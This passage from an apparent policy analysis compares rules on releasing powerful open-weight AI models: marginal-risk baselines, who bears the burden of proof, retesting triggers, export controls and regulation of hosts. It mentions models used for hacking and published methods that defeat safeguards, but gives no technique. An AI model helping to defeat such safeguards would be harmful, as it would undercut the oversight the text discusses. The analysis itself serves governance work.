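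In the same month, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, published draft guidance called AI 800-1. The guidance is voluntary, but it puts more of the burden on developers by recommending that they anticipate misuse of their models and add safeguards. The AI Alliance objected that the draft ignored marginal risk, and pointed out that some recommendations, such as being able to withdraw access to a model, are impossible to follow once the weights are public. NIST's second draft, from January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk.

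The AI Alliance defined marginal risk as risk "relative to risks posed by existing technologies". This definition leaves open whether an AI model released last month counts as an existing technology, so both sides of a release debate could accept it and still disagree.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It excludes risks from information that is already "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model).

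That last condition excludes AI models from the baseline. A developer can excuse dangerous output by showing that a textbook gives the same answer, but not by showing that a competitor's chatbot does. The baseline could still drift indirectly, for example if a developer cites a public website where someone has posted a chatbot's answer.

The reach of the exclusion depends on the meaning of "substantially similar form". Suppose a model collects facts from 40 public papers, puts them in order and explains them to a beginner. The explanation may not be public even though every fact in it is. A model that works out why a particular person's experiment failed gives help that no website contains. Some of the uplift trials suggest that this kind of difference matters. The exclusion also covers only information, so it doesn't apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack itself, even if every technique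 it uses has been published.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lets a developer do less testing of a new model if the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", normally one that has passed the full risk assessment. The new model must not create materially different risks or score materially higher on relevant tests of ability. The developer must also know enough about the reference model's design and safeguards, which makes a competitor's closed model hard to use as a reference.

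The competitor clauses let a company do less because another model is dangerous, while the EU code allows this because another model is acceptably safe. A chain of comparisons under the code could still allow baseline drift, and the risk depends largely on how strictly the EU's AI Office checks that small differences are immaterial.

### Who has to prove what

The rules also differ in who has to show something and how long the answer remains valid.

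| Rule | Who has to show what | Baseline | When the finding ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Meta judges whether the model uniquely enables a threat or gives significant uplift | Existing tools, including AI models | No fixed date |
| Meta, 2026 | Meta shows that mitigations reduce a High model's risk to Moderate | Tools other than general-purpose AI | After a material change; yearly review of the policy |
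| OpenAI, biology threshold | OpenAI judges the model's ability and whether its safeguards are sufficient | Tools of 2021 | After a significant change, such as releasing the weights |
| OpenAI, competitor clause | OpenAI confirms the competitor's release and that weaker safeguards add no meaningful risk | The competitor's safeguards | No fixed date |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic explains its risks and mitigations in public reports | For novel weapons, AI models of 2023 | New report every three to six months |
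| NTIA | People who want restrictions need evidence of added risk | Alternatives with similar benefits and risks | Open to review, with no date |
| NIST draft | Developers assess misuse and choose safeguards, voluntarily | Existing alternatives, emphasised in the second draft | No fixed date |
| SB 53 | Developers assess the risk; the state has to prove a violation | Public sources other than foundation models | Yearly review of the framework |
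| EU code | The developer shows that its model is similarly safe or safer | A safe reference model | When the reference model loses that status |

Under these policies, the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it has met the standard. In OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders can reject it, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic aims to have outside experts review its Risk Reports. Such a review can expose a weak comparison, but it helps most if reviewers see the evidence before release, especially when the company is publishing the model's weights.

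A yearly review is slow for this field. If a company had surveyed open models in June, GLM-5.3 would have made its baseline outdated by the end of August.

### Testing again when abilities jump

Some developers call for new assessments after certain events as well as on set dates. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by Z.ai and Concordia AI, recommends that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change in its training data, later training, design, tool use or form of release. OpenAI requires a new assessment when it enables fine-tuning or when a minor update proves unexpectedly capable.

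These triggers mostly concern what a developer does to its own model. They would have covered the extra training that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, because Z.ai did it, but not necessarily the same training done by an outsider who had downloaded the weights, or a new tool that made every existing model better at hacking. Developers would also need a trigger for outside events, such as a published method that defeats safeguards with a fraction of the resources previously needed.

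Z.ai and Concordia AI partly address this problem by making the risk threshold depend on society's defences. A release crosses the threshold when its danger exceeds what society can absorb. That danger depends on the model's abilities, who is likely to misuse it and where people will use it. A model that is too dangerous to release now could therefore become acceptable after a year of software repairs. They also recommend stricter ability thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

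If a new test shows that a published model is too dangerous, the framework calls for a response from the wider ecosystem. Hosting platforms could remove copies and defenders could prepare, but private copies would remain. When an earlier finding no longer holds, a developer can add safeguards to a closed model the same day, but for an open model the change mainly affects the next release. This is a reason to allow for likely improvements before publishing an open model.

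Governments responded to the 2026 models that could hack mostly by testing them. The American, British and Japanese institutes that measured GLM and Kimi models did what the NTIA had recommended in 2024, at least in collecting and evaluating evidence. It is less clear what governments could do next, because the developers are Chinese and the weights are already public.

The US government took its most forceful step against a closed model. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States. Khawam (2026) reports in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality. A later Lawfare analysis reports that access returned on July 1. No similar order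 could switch off a model that people had already downloaded. Khawam argues that export controls can still help with open weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints.

Governments could limit misuse by regulating the companies that host models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require hosts, as well as developers and users, to secure the systems they control. It describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders may have the advantage, and urges them to fix weaknesses before strong hacking ability becomes widely available. OpenAI competes with many of these hosts, so it has a commercial interest in such rules. But the firms hosting GLM-5.3 did nothing to stop Epoch AI's Firefox attacks, and requiring them to monitor for such attacks would make attacks harder for people who can't run the model privately.
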